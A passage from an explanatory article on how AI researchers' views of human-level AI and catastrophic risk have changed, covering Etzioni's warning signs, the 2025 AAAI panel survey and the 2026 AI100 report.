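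Etzioni remained a sceptic but said what might change his mind. In 2020 he listed "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

Dietterich had given a technical reason for his doubts in a 2015 article with Horvitz. They argued that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms, though they allowed that machines able to redesign themselves might still make significant jumps in ability. Dietterich has supported AI safety research throughout, but he objects to treating extinction as the main question.

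In 2009 David McAllester already expected a singularity, so he had no need to change his mind. The chairs never reported what each panellist thought, so nobody can say how far most of the other panellists' views have shifted.

### The profession in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 AAAI published the findings of its next presidential panel on the future of the field. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Etzioni and Russell all helped write them. About three-quarters of respondents to the panel's survey thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general AI. Around 70 percent opposed a halt to general AI research that would last until people could fully control such systems. But 77 percent prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing general AI.

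These answers make the profession look cautious rather than comfortable. But they come only from people who chose to respond, so they are open to the same doubts as AI Impacts' figures.

The third AI100 report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its 12-person panel, and Norvig was a member. Sheila McIlraith, a 2009 panellist, chairs the committee that oversees the study, according to AI100. Ten years after Stone's panel dismissed superhuman robots, Wooldridge's panel concluded that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It added that existing ethical concerns also need more and more attention.

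The panel has not fully adopted the futurists' view. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the panel's members think the present boom's method of using ever more data and computing is reaching its limits, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The word "emerging" is also vague, and the panel's twelve main conclusions include no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

The panellists were much more direct about the field's record of prediction. They wrote that AI is already transforming mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach. They added that even five years ago, few had foreseen where AI would be today. If the pace continues, they expect the next five years to be just as surprising.
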